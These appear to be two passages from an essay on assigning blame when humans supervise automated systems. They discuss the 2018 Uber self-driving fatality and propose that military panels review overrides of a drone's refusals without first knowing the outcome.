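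A machine's designers also probably do not deserve less blame just because a human was supposed to monitor it. They can reasonably rely on a human to catch some mistakes, but only if that person has enough time and information. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Elish notes that the safety driver's job was to monitor the car's systems and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company. We cannot use a survey of public opinion to decide whether she deserved more blame than Uber, because that depends on how closely a person could be expected to watch the road for hours while the car drove itself, and on what Uber had done to help her.

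The experiments also did not test the effect of luck, because someone came to harm in every story about cars and doctors. They do not show how people would judge two officers who ignored a good warning and happened to kill only fighters. Those officers took the same risk as a pair who killed mourners, but most people would probably never hear about them.

An army could try to correct for this in its own inquiries by asking a panel of officers whether the override was reasonable before telling them who died. The panel would see what the key-holders saw on their screens, along with the drone's record of correct and false refusals. The panel should also review some overrides that turned out well, or its members will soon guess that every case they see ended badly.
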